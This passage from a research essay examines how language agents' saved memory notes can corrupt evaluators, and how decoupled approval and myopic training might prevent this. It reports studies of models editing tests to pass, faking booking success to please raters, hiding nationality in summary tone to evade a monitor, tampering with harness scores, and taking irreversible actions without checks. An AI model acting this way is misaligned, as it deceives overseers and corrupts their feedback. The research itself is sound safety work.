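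The theorem of Everitt and colleagues also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which is false if notes can only be added to the store. The agent could return to an earlier state if it were allowed to delete notes, but an agent trained to write flattering notes is unlikely to delete them. A reset by the developer solves both problems by returning the store to an earlier state and giving the evaluator a safe state from which to rate.

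### Shared reasoning and shared stores

Even a note that raises every rating equally can defeat decoupling if the agent doesn't draw the executed write and the query independently. This is an easy mistake to make with language agents, which often reason in text before they act. If the agent draws both notes from the same reasoning, they tend to match.

Suppose the agent focuses its reasoning on making a good impression half the time, and each draw is then flattering with 90% probability. The other half of the time, it focuses on the bug, and each draw is flattering with 10% probability. Overall, half of the notes are flattering. The executed note is flattering in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of cases when the query is flattering, but in only 18% when the query is accurate.

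In this example, the true rating is 0 for a flattering query and 1 for an accurate one, and a flattering note in the store adds 10 to every rating. If the note is present for 82% of flattering queries and 18% of accurate ones, the average rating is 8.2 for a flattering query and $1 + 1.8 = 2.8$ for an accurate one. The flattering query is wrongly rated higher, even though decoupling should handle this kind of corruption. The order flips whenever the first percentage exceeds the second by more than 10 points.

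If training changes only how the agent chooses a note after reasoning, the reasoning can be treated as part of the agent's situation, and the two draws are independent once it is fixed. But if training also reinforces the reasoning, the problem returns. Reasoning about the bug leads to an average rating of 1.9, and reasoning about impressions leads to 9.1, so training would make the agent think more about impressions. To keep the draws independent, the agent has to reason separately for each one, without seeing the other draft.

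A shared store causes less trouble, because the two draws both depend on what the store contains but are independent for any given contents. The risk comes from pooling ratings from different stores without recording which store each came from, for example to train a model that predicts ratings.

Suppose general praise adds 10 points to every rating in half of the stores. The agent proposes flattering notes 90% of the time in those stores and 10% of the time in the others. Ignoring the effect of newly saved notes, the pooled ratings average 9 for flattering notes and 2 for accurate ones, even though accurate notes are rated 1 point higher in every store. The same confounding biased Q-learning without the importance-sampling correction.

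### Different readers of the same note

An overseer's only effect on training may come from correcting faults. Suppose each correction gives the agent a reward of −1, and the overseer normally catches 80% of faults. Faulty work then earns an average of −0.8, and sound work earns 0. If a note in memory saying that the agent needs little checking leads the overseer to catch only 20% of faults, the average for faulty work rises to −0.2.

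The note reduces the difference between good and bad work instead of adding the same amount to both. Bad work can then rank above good work if it has some other advantage. If cutting corners also earns the agent 0.5 for speed, its average feedback rises from −0.3 to +0.3, and training starts to favour it. Myopic optimisation stops the note from getting credit for this later feedback, but neither it nor decoupling makes the overseer check more carefully.

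The table shows how each kind of note affects each reader, and what protects the feedback.

| Reader | General praise | Praise for one kind of note or work | Instructions for later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | All ratings rise. Decoupling keeps their order right until they reach the top of the scale. | Ratings of that kind rise. Decoupling fails once enough stores contain the note, so the evaluator needs a clean store. | The note's own rating is unaffected if the evaluator gives it before seeing later results. |
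| Overseer | Checking decreases and faults go uncorrected. The overseer needs to check without relying on the note. | Faults in the favoured kind of work go uncorrected. The overseer needs to check without relying on the note. | Later work may look better than it is. Myopic optimisation removes the credit for the note. |
| Agent in later sessions | The agent may check its own work less. Myopic optimisation removes the credit for any higher ratings that follow. | The agent may write more such notes even without further training. A reset stops this. | The agent may follow the instructions. Myopic optimisation removes the credit for the note, but the instructions stay until someone deletes them. |

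## Do saved notes change later judgments in language agents?

Saved notes change later judgments, sometimes enough to reverse which of two things a model prefers. Separate experiments show that training can teach language models to influence whoever rates them. A short literature search found no experiment that combines the two by training an agent whose notes an evaluator later reads.

### Notes about kindness and strictness

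Liang and colleagues had agents hold harmless conversations and save notes, then compared how the same models behaved in new sessions with and without those notes. In some conversations, the user described a painful event such as losing a pet, asked for kindness, and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurts. In others, the user blamed a setback such as a failed exam on feedback that had let errors through, and wanted correction instead of reassurance. Each model wrote ten notes for each kind of conversation.

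The new session loaded one note automatically. The user then asked for feedback on unrelated work, such as a mathematical solution, an argument or a pair of poems. The tests covered five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table gives some of the results.

| Notes | Judgment | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
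| Kindness | Prefers the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84% |
| Kindness | Misses an error in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Misses a fallacy in the user's argument | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 26% |
| Strictness | Prefers the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |
| Strictness | Finds a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |

The notes about strictness had more consistent effects than the notes about kindness. They shifted judgments against the user in all 15 comparisons across the five Claude models, while the notes about kindness shifted judgments significantly in the user's favour in 14 of 20. This may be because 92% of the notes about strictness contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes about kindness.

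### Offsets and changed rankings

Decoupled approval can still work when a note adds the same amount to every rating, so whether the ratings all change equally matters as much as how much they change. The clearest evidence on this comes from the poems, where the model had to choose one of two, because adding the same amount to both ratings can't change which poem it rates higher.

Random choice could explain part of the result, but not the changes in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7. A note that only made Sonnet 4.6 less careful would move its preference for the weaker poem from 21% towards 50%, and it moved to 55%. But Sonnet 5 started near 50% and moved to 84%, while Opus 4.7's preference for the stronger poem fell from 55% to 24%. Carelessness wouldn't move either model so far from 50%. In one example, Opus 4.8 rejected the user's poem in all 40 replies without memory, but with one particular note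 it chose that poem in all four replies, whichever poem came first.

The notes therefore affected the two poems differently. However, only one poem in each pair was the user's, so a note could have raised the ratings of all the user's poems equally. Under decoupled approval, every proposal comes from the same agent, so a note to be kind to that agent might raise the ratings of all its proposals equally. The poem results show that a note can make a model favour one person's work over another's, but not that it would make the model favour some of a single agent's proposals over others.

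The mathematics test used only incorrect solutions, all of them the user's. Sonnet 4.6 endorsed about 7 percentage points more of them with the notes. If it already endorsed nearly every correct solution, the notes could hardly raise that rate, so the gap between its endorsement rates for correct and incorrect solutions shrank by about 7 points.

Opus 4.7's rise to finding flaws in 60% of sound arguments doesn't by itself show that it ranks arguments differently, because a model that had become equally strict about everything would also find more flaws in them. The rise would still make a pass-or-fail rating less informative. If the model fails 60% of sound arguments, its failure rate for unsound ones can be at most 40 points higher.

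The smallest shifts were in the grading of olympiad proofs, where models chose one of four grades, scored from 0 to 3. Notes about kindness raised the grades of flawed proofs by an average of 0.18 for Opus 4.7 and 0.11 for Opus 4.8. Notes about strictness lowered the grades of strong proofs for all five Claude models, by up to 0.21. A drop of 0.21 could mean that about one proof in five fell by one grade. Decoupling could handle this if every proof was equally likely to drop, because the average effect would be the same for all of them, but the effect would not be uniform if doubtful proofs were more likely to drop. Strong proofs still got lower grades when Liang and colleagues gave the models a reference solution and a marking scheme.

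These experiments are only indirect evidence about an agent's influence on its own ratings. The agent was judging a user's work, nobody was rating the agent for training, and it had no reward to gain from its notes. Liang and colleagues also scripted the conversations and chose later tasks where the notes should not apply. The results show that such errors can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

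### Notes that weaken checks and tests

A note can also change feedback by changing what the agent does. Some of the notes came from users who had told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during small chores. In later tasks with much higher stakes, Sonnet 4.6 took an irreversible action without the necessary check in 66 to 81% of runs, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. Without notes, both rates were below 1%. In many of these tasks, the missing check was a question to the user, who had no chance to object. An overseer who isn't asked would give fewer corrections even if they were as alert as before.

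Reading the notes wouldn't reliably reveal the danger. Notes that a model judge rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests. The program was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, so changing the test was the right repair. After ten such sessions, a typical note was an instruction to update the test whenever it disagreed with the program. Liang and colleagues then used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without notes and 74% with them, mostly by editing the tests. Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%.

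Some of the rise in Opus 4.8's cheating rate came from finishing more runs, because runs that reached the 300-message limit counted as honest. Among finished runs, the rate still rose from 60% to 95%. For Opus 4.7, counting only finished runs reduces the rise from 19 points to 7.

If a developer trained on test results, an edited test would give bad code a passing grade. The notes would then have led to tampering, even though they began as an accurate record of a legitimate repair. Condensing the sessions into notes also mattered. When the program was faulty and the test was right, Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs with its own notes, but in 1% of runs with the full transcripts of the same sessions. The notes presumably kept the procedure but left out the circumstances that justified it. Each figure is based on six sequences of sessions per model, so the exact rates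 may depend heavily on a few notes.

### Opinions that become facts

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the models' notes mostly recorded what users wanted. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user makes a doubtful claim. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends keeping everything under a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

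The benchmark has 1,600 tasks. Each consists of a five-turn conversation containing the claim, followed by a new session with three neutral questions. Before the new session, Mao and colleagues deleted everything except the notes the agent chose to save. They ran the tasks on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and used another model to judge whether the later answers relied on the claim.

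The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second figure isn't zero because a model may reach the same view without any memory of the conversation. A saved claim also influenced answers in other subject areas, where the rates were 43.4% with the claim saved and 17.8% without.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the note, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to reach the same view later. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 points to 28.4, so differences between claims explain only a little of it. Differences between models may explain more.

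Mao and colleagues also told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. Under Hermes-Agent, this cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. The new reliance rate is slightly below the 30.0% for runs that originally saved nothing, even though 14.2% of runs still saved the claim. Either the instruction made the remaining notes less harmful, or it also made the model more sceptical.

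In 38.8% of the benchmark's runs, the agent saved the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, giving it more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0%, the note left out who had made the claim. An evaluator reading such a note might mistake an opinion for background information. If the opinion was the agent's own view of its work, the evaluator would have no sign that it came from an interested party.

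Newer models relied on the claim much less often overall. Under Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 relied on it in 70.8% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, in 15.2%. But the newest models in the four families that Mao and colleagues compared across generations still relied on the claim more often when they had saved it (40.8% of runs) than when they had not (16.8%).

### Evaluators that see earlier records

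Some model evaluators have their own memory. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes judges that store reports on the current case, evidence from earlier steps, and lessons from past evaluations, such as lists of common failures. These records can help a judge apply the same standard to similar cases, but they can also carry old errors into new ratings.

A misleading record can sway a judge even when the judge has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two judges assessed the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One judge gave it 0.99. The other had received a false pre-screening message, deferred to its supposed expert source, and failed the migration with 0.70. This resembles an evaluator finding a misleading note in the agent's store. However, the researchers supplied the message, and a single example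 can't show whether the message would have lowered every rating equally.

Different parts of a record can also have opposing effects. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases separately from their recorded outcomes. Strong past cases made the new one look weaker by comparison, while recorded approvals made its approval more likely. An agent's note that its last three repairs were approved might therefore raise its next rating more than a note that also described how good those repairs were.

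The same paper cites Temkit (2026), which found across 12 models that positive or negative earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments most when the model was uncertain. Such a shift can change a ranking. Suppose a sound proposal deserves a score of 0.7 and a doubtful one 0.5. If a positive record adds 0.3 to the doubtful proposal's score and nothing to the sound one's, the doubtful proposal ranks first, 0.8 to 0.7, and decoupling doesn't correct the order.

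Stored scores might cause a related problem called anchoring, in which a judge stays too close to a number it has already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies this effect in judges that can see earlier scores. An evaluator would be in the same position if it could open files where an agent stores grades with its past work.

### Training models to influence their raters

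None of these memory experiments trained the models, so they don't show whether an agent would learn to exploit these effects. Evidence about learning comes from experiments where the model influences a rater through its current answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failed attempt, and they gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

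The model also learned to treat users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, only some users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the prompt contained background information about each user. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this.

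Williams and colleagues note that models usually know nothing about the paid annotators who rate them, and so can't target individuals. Persistent memory could remove that protection, because an agent that saved notes on how each evaluator reacted would have the kind of information that let the model in their experiments single out vulnerable users. That model got its information from background details in the prompt, not from notes it had written.

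Myopic optimisation would not have prevented the harmful encouragement, because each of those conversations had only one reply, which the user rated. Decoupling would not have helped either, since a user who likes harmful encouragement would also rate it highly as a separate query. In another setting, the model's advice led users to try something harmful, and their later ratings rose because the experience was pleasant. Myopic optimisation would not credit the advice for those later ratings.

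Filtering the training data sometimes made the behaviour subtler. When another model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped claiming false success but learned to steer users away from booking. An agent trained with a filter that removes flattering notes might likewise learn to write notes that flatter less obviously.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of Denison and colleagues (2024), who explored whether models could progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. Denison and colleagues used a carefully designed series of training tasks and found such tampering only in very rare cases. Exploiting an evaluator's weaknesses therefore seems easier to learn than altering the reward mechanism, at least in these experiments.

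Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small models each do a task and then grade themselves. In one condition, this grade became the reward, which gave the model direct control over it. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external score set the reward.

On summarisation, self-grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on a 0-to-1 scale when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On sentiment classification and arithmetic, the gap was near zero or negative when self-grades didn't affect the reward. The 0.55 gap may overstate the models' confidence, because the external score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

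Africa and Ting call the separation of grade and reward "decoupling", but it differs from decoupled approval. Their external score doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself, whereas an evaluator under decoupled approval may still read the agent's notes. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

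Models can also learn to mislead a separate judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems using verdicts from a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The setup suppressed the models' written reasoning, which probably made the problems harder.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make its evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This suggests that a few reliable ratings can help a lot, though saved notes, unlike mathematics problems, usually have no correct answer.

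Models may also reason about their evaluators without special prompting. OpenAI reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had exchanged messages on a shared board and attacked an outside company. According to METR, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

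### Agents that change how they are scored

The closest evidence about lasting changes to feedback comes from self-improving agents, which repeatedly edit their own harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and tests. After each round of edits, the system scores the new version and decides whether to keep it. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits that made a version appear better without improving it, or that broke rules such as those on access and record-keeping. In their opening example, two lines in a large set of otherwise harmless edits replace the measured accuracy with 1.0.

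Wang and colleagues tested possible auditors by inserting pairs of harmful and harmless edits into real sets of changes. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then used it to audit published runs from five systems, four of them self-improving. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and edits its own workspace but not its harness.

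| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | no record of ancestry |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Most of the findings behind the lowest rates may be false alarms. If the auditor wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits and the errors are independent, a round with three harmless edits has an 18% chance of at least one false finding, about the same as AFlow's rate. False alarms are less likely to explain the highest rates unless rounds contain many separate edits. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the auditor's findings by hand. They define tampering without reference to intent.

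In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. A saved note can last in the same way. But persistence alone doesn't show that an edit helped a version win selection, because a harmless or even slightly harmful edit could last just as long if it was made early alongside a useful one.

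## How could memory writing be trained with decoupled approval?

An agent could learn to write notes by drafting two at the end of each session, saving one, and training on an evaluator's rating of the other. Nobody appears to have tried this. Existing methods often score a note by what happens after the agent saves it. This measures usefulness directly, but it also favours notes that mislead the evaluator.

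### Learning from later success

The reinforcement-learning methods that Asadolahi and colleagues mention reward an agent's memory operations when later tasks succeed. Loan Applications, a two-step environment that Farquhar and colleagues built to test myopic optimisation, shows how reward for a later result can reinforce an earlier step. The environment has no persistent store, but its first step is much like saving a note. A language model reads a loan application and summarises the relevant factors. The same model then sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application.

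The task is deliberately unfair. The "correct" decision is always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, which agrees with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The summary is supposed to leave out nationality, and a second model, the monitor, subtracts up to 1 point if the summary refers to nationality. The decision scores 1 point if correct and −1 if not.

If $w$ is the summary, $x$ the application, $r_1$ the monitor's penalty and $r_2$ the reward for the decision, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the summary-writing policy in the direction

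$$(r_1 + r_2)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w \mid x)$$

Myopic optimisation leaves out $r_2$. The table shows the average credit for three kinds of summary, assuming no discounting and a second step that makes the best use of each summary.

| Summary | Penalty | Decision reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
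| Hints at it without alerting the monitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the hint, and the model learned to hint. Its decisions earned an average reward above 0.4, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002. The model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. One summary described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, while another stressed how little disposable income an English applicant with the same income and expenses had left. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's reward fell sharply.

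The myopic model earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The equal credit in the last two rows shows that its training neither penalised nor rewarded a hidden hint, so the model had no incentive to develop one.

A better rating for the summary would not necessarily have stopped the ordinary model from hiding nationality in the tone. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention it before training.

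Ordinary training doesn't always find strategies that span several steps. Farquhar and colleagues also built an environment in which two agents bid in a series of auctions and could have profited by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of signalling to each other but settled into ordinary bidding. The researchers suspect this was due to the learning setup, which had longer episodes and updates from more than one agent. An agent that saves notes over many sessions may also be slow to discover how to influence its later ratings.

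### Letting scores decide which notes survive

A memory system can favour certain notes without training the model at all. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdMem*, describe a system in which a critic's scores determine which notes an agent uses and keeps:

1. Before each action, the agent states what it expects the action to achieve.
2. The critic, a second copy of the model, waits for the result. It gives a score of 1 if the result met the expectation and advanced the task, and 0 otherwise. It then writes a note about the action, the score and what would have worked better.
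3. The note starts with a utility of 1, the maximum. In later tasks, the system ranks such notes by their utility multiplied by the similarity between the old situation and the current one, and shows the agent up to three of them.
4. The critic scores the agent's next action. A score of 1 raises the utility of the notes the agent has just seen, and a score of 0 lowers it.
5. After a note has been in the store for 500 rounds of retrieval, the system removes it from the index if it comes up in fewer than 1% of rounds.

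The feedback loop therefore runs from a later score to an earlier note. The system estimates utilities by assuming that an action succeeds if at least one of the retrieved notes helps:

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - v_i\,\kappa_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the utility of note $i$ and $\kappa_i$ is its similarity to the current situation. Suppose the invoicing assistant retrieves a single note, with a similarity of 0.8. The note's utility $v$ will drift towards the level at which $0.8v$ equals the share of actions the critic passes. If the critic passes 60% of actions, that level is 0.75. If the note recommends confident confirmations that mislead the critic into passing 76%, the level is 0.95, and the note ranks above an honest one.

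A useless note can also get a high utility, because the formula doesn't account for actions that would have succeeded without any notes and so credits retrieved notes for those successes too. For example, a note of empty praise could keep a high utility without ever helping if it is retrieved before easy tasks. The praise may even reach the critic, which receives the context the agent had before acting, and that context can include retrieved notes.

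Neither myopic optimisation nor decoupling would solve this problem, because both work by changing the policy update, and here there is none. Even if a developer used decoupled approval to train an agent to write notes, managing its store this way could still favour misleading notes over time.

However, the choice of which notes to keep seems to affect performance. Across 707 tasks in eight environments, an agent with AdMem solved 441, while an agent with no memory between tasks solved 388. An older method that saves routines from successful runs and never removes them solved only 312. Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to bad routines that stay in the store and are retrieved repeatedly. They ran each configuration only once, and the clearest gain was on 60 planning problems, where the number solved rose from 20 to 46. A training method that ignores later results would lack information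 that seems useful for choosing which notes to keep.

### A candidate procedure

The following procedure applies decoupled approval to memory writes. It is based on the policy-gradient algorithm of Uesato and colleagues but has no published results. It treats everything the agent adds, changes or deletes at the end of a session as one action.

1. Copy the store at the end of the session. This snapshot stays fixed until the evaluator has finished.
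2. Have the agent draft two memory updates, $a$ and $k$, from the same policy. Both drafts start from the same session record and store, but the agent reasons separately for each and doesn't see the other.
3. Save $a$ to the live store and set $k$ aside.
4. Show the evaluator the session record, the snapshot and $k$, and ask how useful $k$ would be in later sessions. The evaluator sees neither $a$ nor the live store.
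5. Update the policy using only $k$ and its rating. Neither draft gets credit for later scores.

The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\tilde{d} - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid x, m)$$

where $x$ is the session record, $m$ is the content of the store, $\tilde{d}$ is the observed rating and $b$ is a baseline for that situation. The log-probability of a draft is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, including any reasoning that led to it. A rating above the baseline makes the whole draft more likely.

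Suppose the invoicing assistant writes two drafts of a memory note. In the first, it praises its own reliability, and in the second, it records that the export still fails on credit notes. The first draft is stored, but the evaluator sees only the second and gives it 0.6. Because that score is above the baseline of 0.5, the update makes accurate notes more likely. If the drafts had come in the opposite order, the accurate one would have been stored, and the flattering one would have received 0.4 and become less likely.

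In the first case, the store contains a flattering note, and the procedure doesn't remove it. Training only changes what the assistant writes later. If half of its drafts are flattering at the start of training, so are half of the notes it saves then. A developer would need to clear the store before deploying the assistant, or screen drafts before saving them.

The developer also has to decide which snapshot to use. A copy of the current store contains all the saved facts, but also any persuasive notes from earlier sessions. A copy that someone has reviewed is safer but may be out of date. If the reviewed copy is a week old and the assistant recorded the failing export two days ago, another note about the same failure will look new and valuable, and the assistant could learn to repeat itself. Giving the evaluator the records of recent sessions would help, although the assistant wrote parts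 of those too.

### What the second draft adds

It would be simpler to draft one note, have the evaluator rate it, and then save it. Waiting for the rating is impractical for ordinary actions but matters less for notes, because the assistant might write only one update per session, and that update isn't needed until the next session starts. If the evaluator can rate the note before then, the note can't influence its own rating from inside the store.

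The second draft matters when ratings come late. If a firm runs ten sessions a day and someone reviews the notes on Friday, each note has to enter the store long before anyone rates it.

A snapshot keeps the saved note out of the files the evaluator reads, but the note can reach the evaluator in other ways. Suppose the firm's manager is also the evaluator and sees the live store during the week. After reading a flattering note, the manager adds 0.3 to every rating on Friday. If the manager rates the saved note, an accurate note gets 0.6 and a flattering one gets 0.7, even if the snapshot is clean. If the manager instead rates a separate draft, and the assistant saves a flattering note 20% of the time, an accurate draft averages 0.66 and a flattering one 0.46. As before, rating a separate draft works only if the praise raises all ratings equally.

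Decoupling also limits how much hindsight affects the manager's ratings. By Friday, the manager knows how the week went and may rate a saved note by its results, which would undo the benefit of myopic optimisation. The manager can't rate a draft this way if it was never saved, because it has no results.

But this separation weakens as the agent becomes more consistent. If 95% of its drafts are nearly identical, the two drafts match in about 90% of sessions. In those sessions, a manager who has seen the results of the saved note knows what happened after a note almost identical to the one they are rating.

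The extra draft costs little. The agent has to generate more text, but the evaluator still rates only one draft per session.

### Predicting whether a note will help

The main difficulty is that the evaluator has to predict how useful a note will be. Wang, Lu and colleagues point out that the value of advice about how to act is "not observable at write time". Decoupling makes the prediction harder because the evaluator has to imagine whole sessions that will never happen when it judges an unsaved note.

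The note about the failing export, for instance, is useful only if someone works on the export again. Suppose the true chance of this is 30% and the note would then save an hour, so its expected value is 0.3 hours. Any single result would show a saving of either one hour or none, which is a noisy measure of that value, but the average over many similar notes would approach 0.3. An evaluator who puts the chance at 50% will overvalue every such note by 0.2 hours, and more ratings won't correct the mistake. Ratings based on foresight can therefore be more accurate than a few results but less accurate than the average of many.

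Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column of the table shows each one applied to a draft note.

| Basis for approval | Question about a draft note |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Would the note help the evaluator if they took over the invoicing software? |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Would the note help the assistant? |
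| The evaluator asks a more capable predictor | What does a research team or a prediction market expect? |
| The evaluator finishes the task in a simulation | How well does the evaluator do with the note in a test copy of the software? |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | How well does the assistant do with the note in a test copy? |
| The evaluator uses the real outcome | How well does the assistant do in real sessions? |

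They expect the second method will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main experiments. The last method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

An unsaved draft has no results of its own, but a developer could create some by putting the draft in a copy of the store, letting a fixed version of the agent work with it, and using the result as the rating. In Loan Applications, Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar idea, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

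The model in training quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. A frozen reader prevents the agent from developing a code with its future self, but the agent can still learn what sways that reader. A fixed assistant that trusts confident notes would have the same weakness, so a test session can't safely replace the evaluator's judgement.

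An evaluator can be useful without being able to write perfect notes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn after each action, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. To meet this condition for notes, the evaluator would need to know exactly how much reward an expert would earn in later sessions with each draft. The theorem also concerns the reward the task measures, which may differ from what the developer wants.

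Real predictions contain errors. In Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. This made the fully myopic agent less reliable at the intended task. Giving the agent a somewhat longer horizon restored performance without reward hacking, even when the noise was large. But the myopic agent cheated more with very noisy approval than with no approval. If this also holds for notes, training on bad predictions of their usefulness could be less safe than leaving note-writing out of training.

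A developer with few human ratings would probably train a model to predict them. Heath did something similar in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. The difference between the two estimates was the approval. Heath warns that a learned approval model brings back the original problem, because it is an imperfect measure that an agent might exploit. The best agent in Camera Dropbox never cheated, but it rarely did the task. A trial with notes should therefore measure whether the notes help, because an agent that writes nothing useful would also have a low rate of flattery.

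### The cost of myopic training

The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are the closest test of the myopic half of this procedure on a language model. In the programming task described earlier, myopia lowered the model's reward but not the quality of its code. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model would write the same test ten times when asked for a function that sorts a list. The test used a list already in order, so the function could pass by returning its input unchanged. The myopic model called Python's sorting function.

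However, the starting point was artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They think the prompt affected how the model explored and learned. They ran each method ten times on the programming task and five times on Loan Applications, so chance is unlikely to explain the main differences.

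Myopic training works less well when a good strategy makes no sense to the evaluator. An assistant trained on later success might develop a private shorthand that fits twenty facts into one line and helps it greatly in the next session. An evaluator who couldn't read the shorthand would give it a low rating, so the assistant would have to write longer notes. The firm would lose some efficiency but keep notes that its staff can check. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend their method for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and thought the method would become important once agents could reliably hide what they were doing.

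The work of evaluation also depends on how much the evaluator has to judge at once. Myopic optimisation can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit the evaluator can assess accurately. An evaluator can easily assess one note about an export, but not a reorganisation of 200 notes, because the agent could delete a warning in one file and add praise in another. Rating the two changes separately makes each easier to check, but the evaluator may then miss their combined effect. Myopic training would at least not reward the agent for making one change to prepare for the other.

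An agent that already writes flattering notes could probably learn to stop. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, Farquhar and colleagues started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. With myopic training, it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. But the grid world resets after every episode, whereas a retrained assistant would still have its old notes and might follow them.

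### Choosing between trained versions

Even if every update is myopic, the developer still has to choose which version of the agent to use. Training produces many checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), and developers also compare settings such as the number of notes to retrieve. Choosing among these versions by their scores over many sessions can bring back the incentive that the myopic updates removed, as with the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested.

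As an invented example, suppose the assistant's work gets 0.5 when the store contains no flattering note and 0.9 when it contains at least one. Checkpoint A saves a flattering note in 1% of sessions and checkpoint B in 5%. Each starts with an empty store and runs for 20 sessions, and nobody removes any notes. The average share of sessions that begin with a flattering note in the store is

$$1 - \frac{1 - (1-p)^{20}}{20p}$$

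where $p$ is the chance of saving a flattering note in each session. This gives 9% for A and 36% for B.

| Checkpoint | Chance of a flattering note per session | Sessions that begin with one in the store | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 0.54 |
| B | 5% | 36% | 0.64 |

The developer would choose B unless A's work was better by more than about 0.11. Random differences between checkpoints are enough to cause this. The risk grows with the number of checkpoints, since a larger set is more likely to include one with an unusually strong tendency to flatter. If the developer resumes training from B and repeats the process, the tendency can build up.

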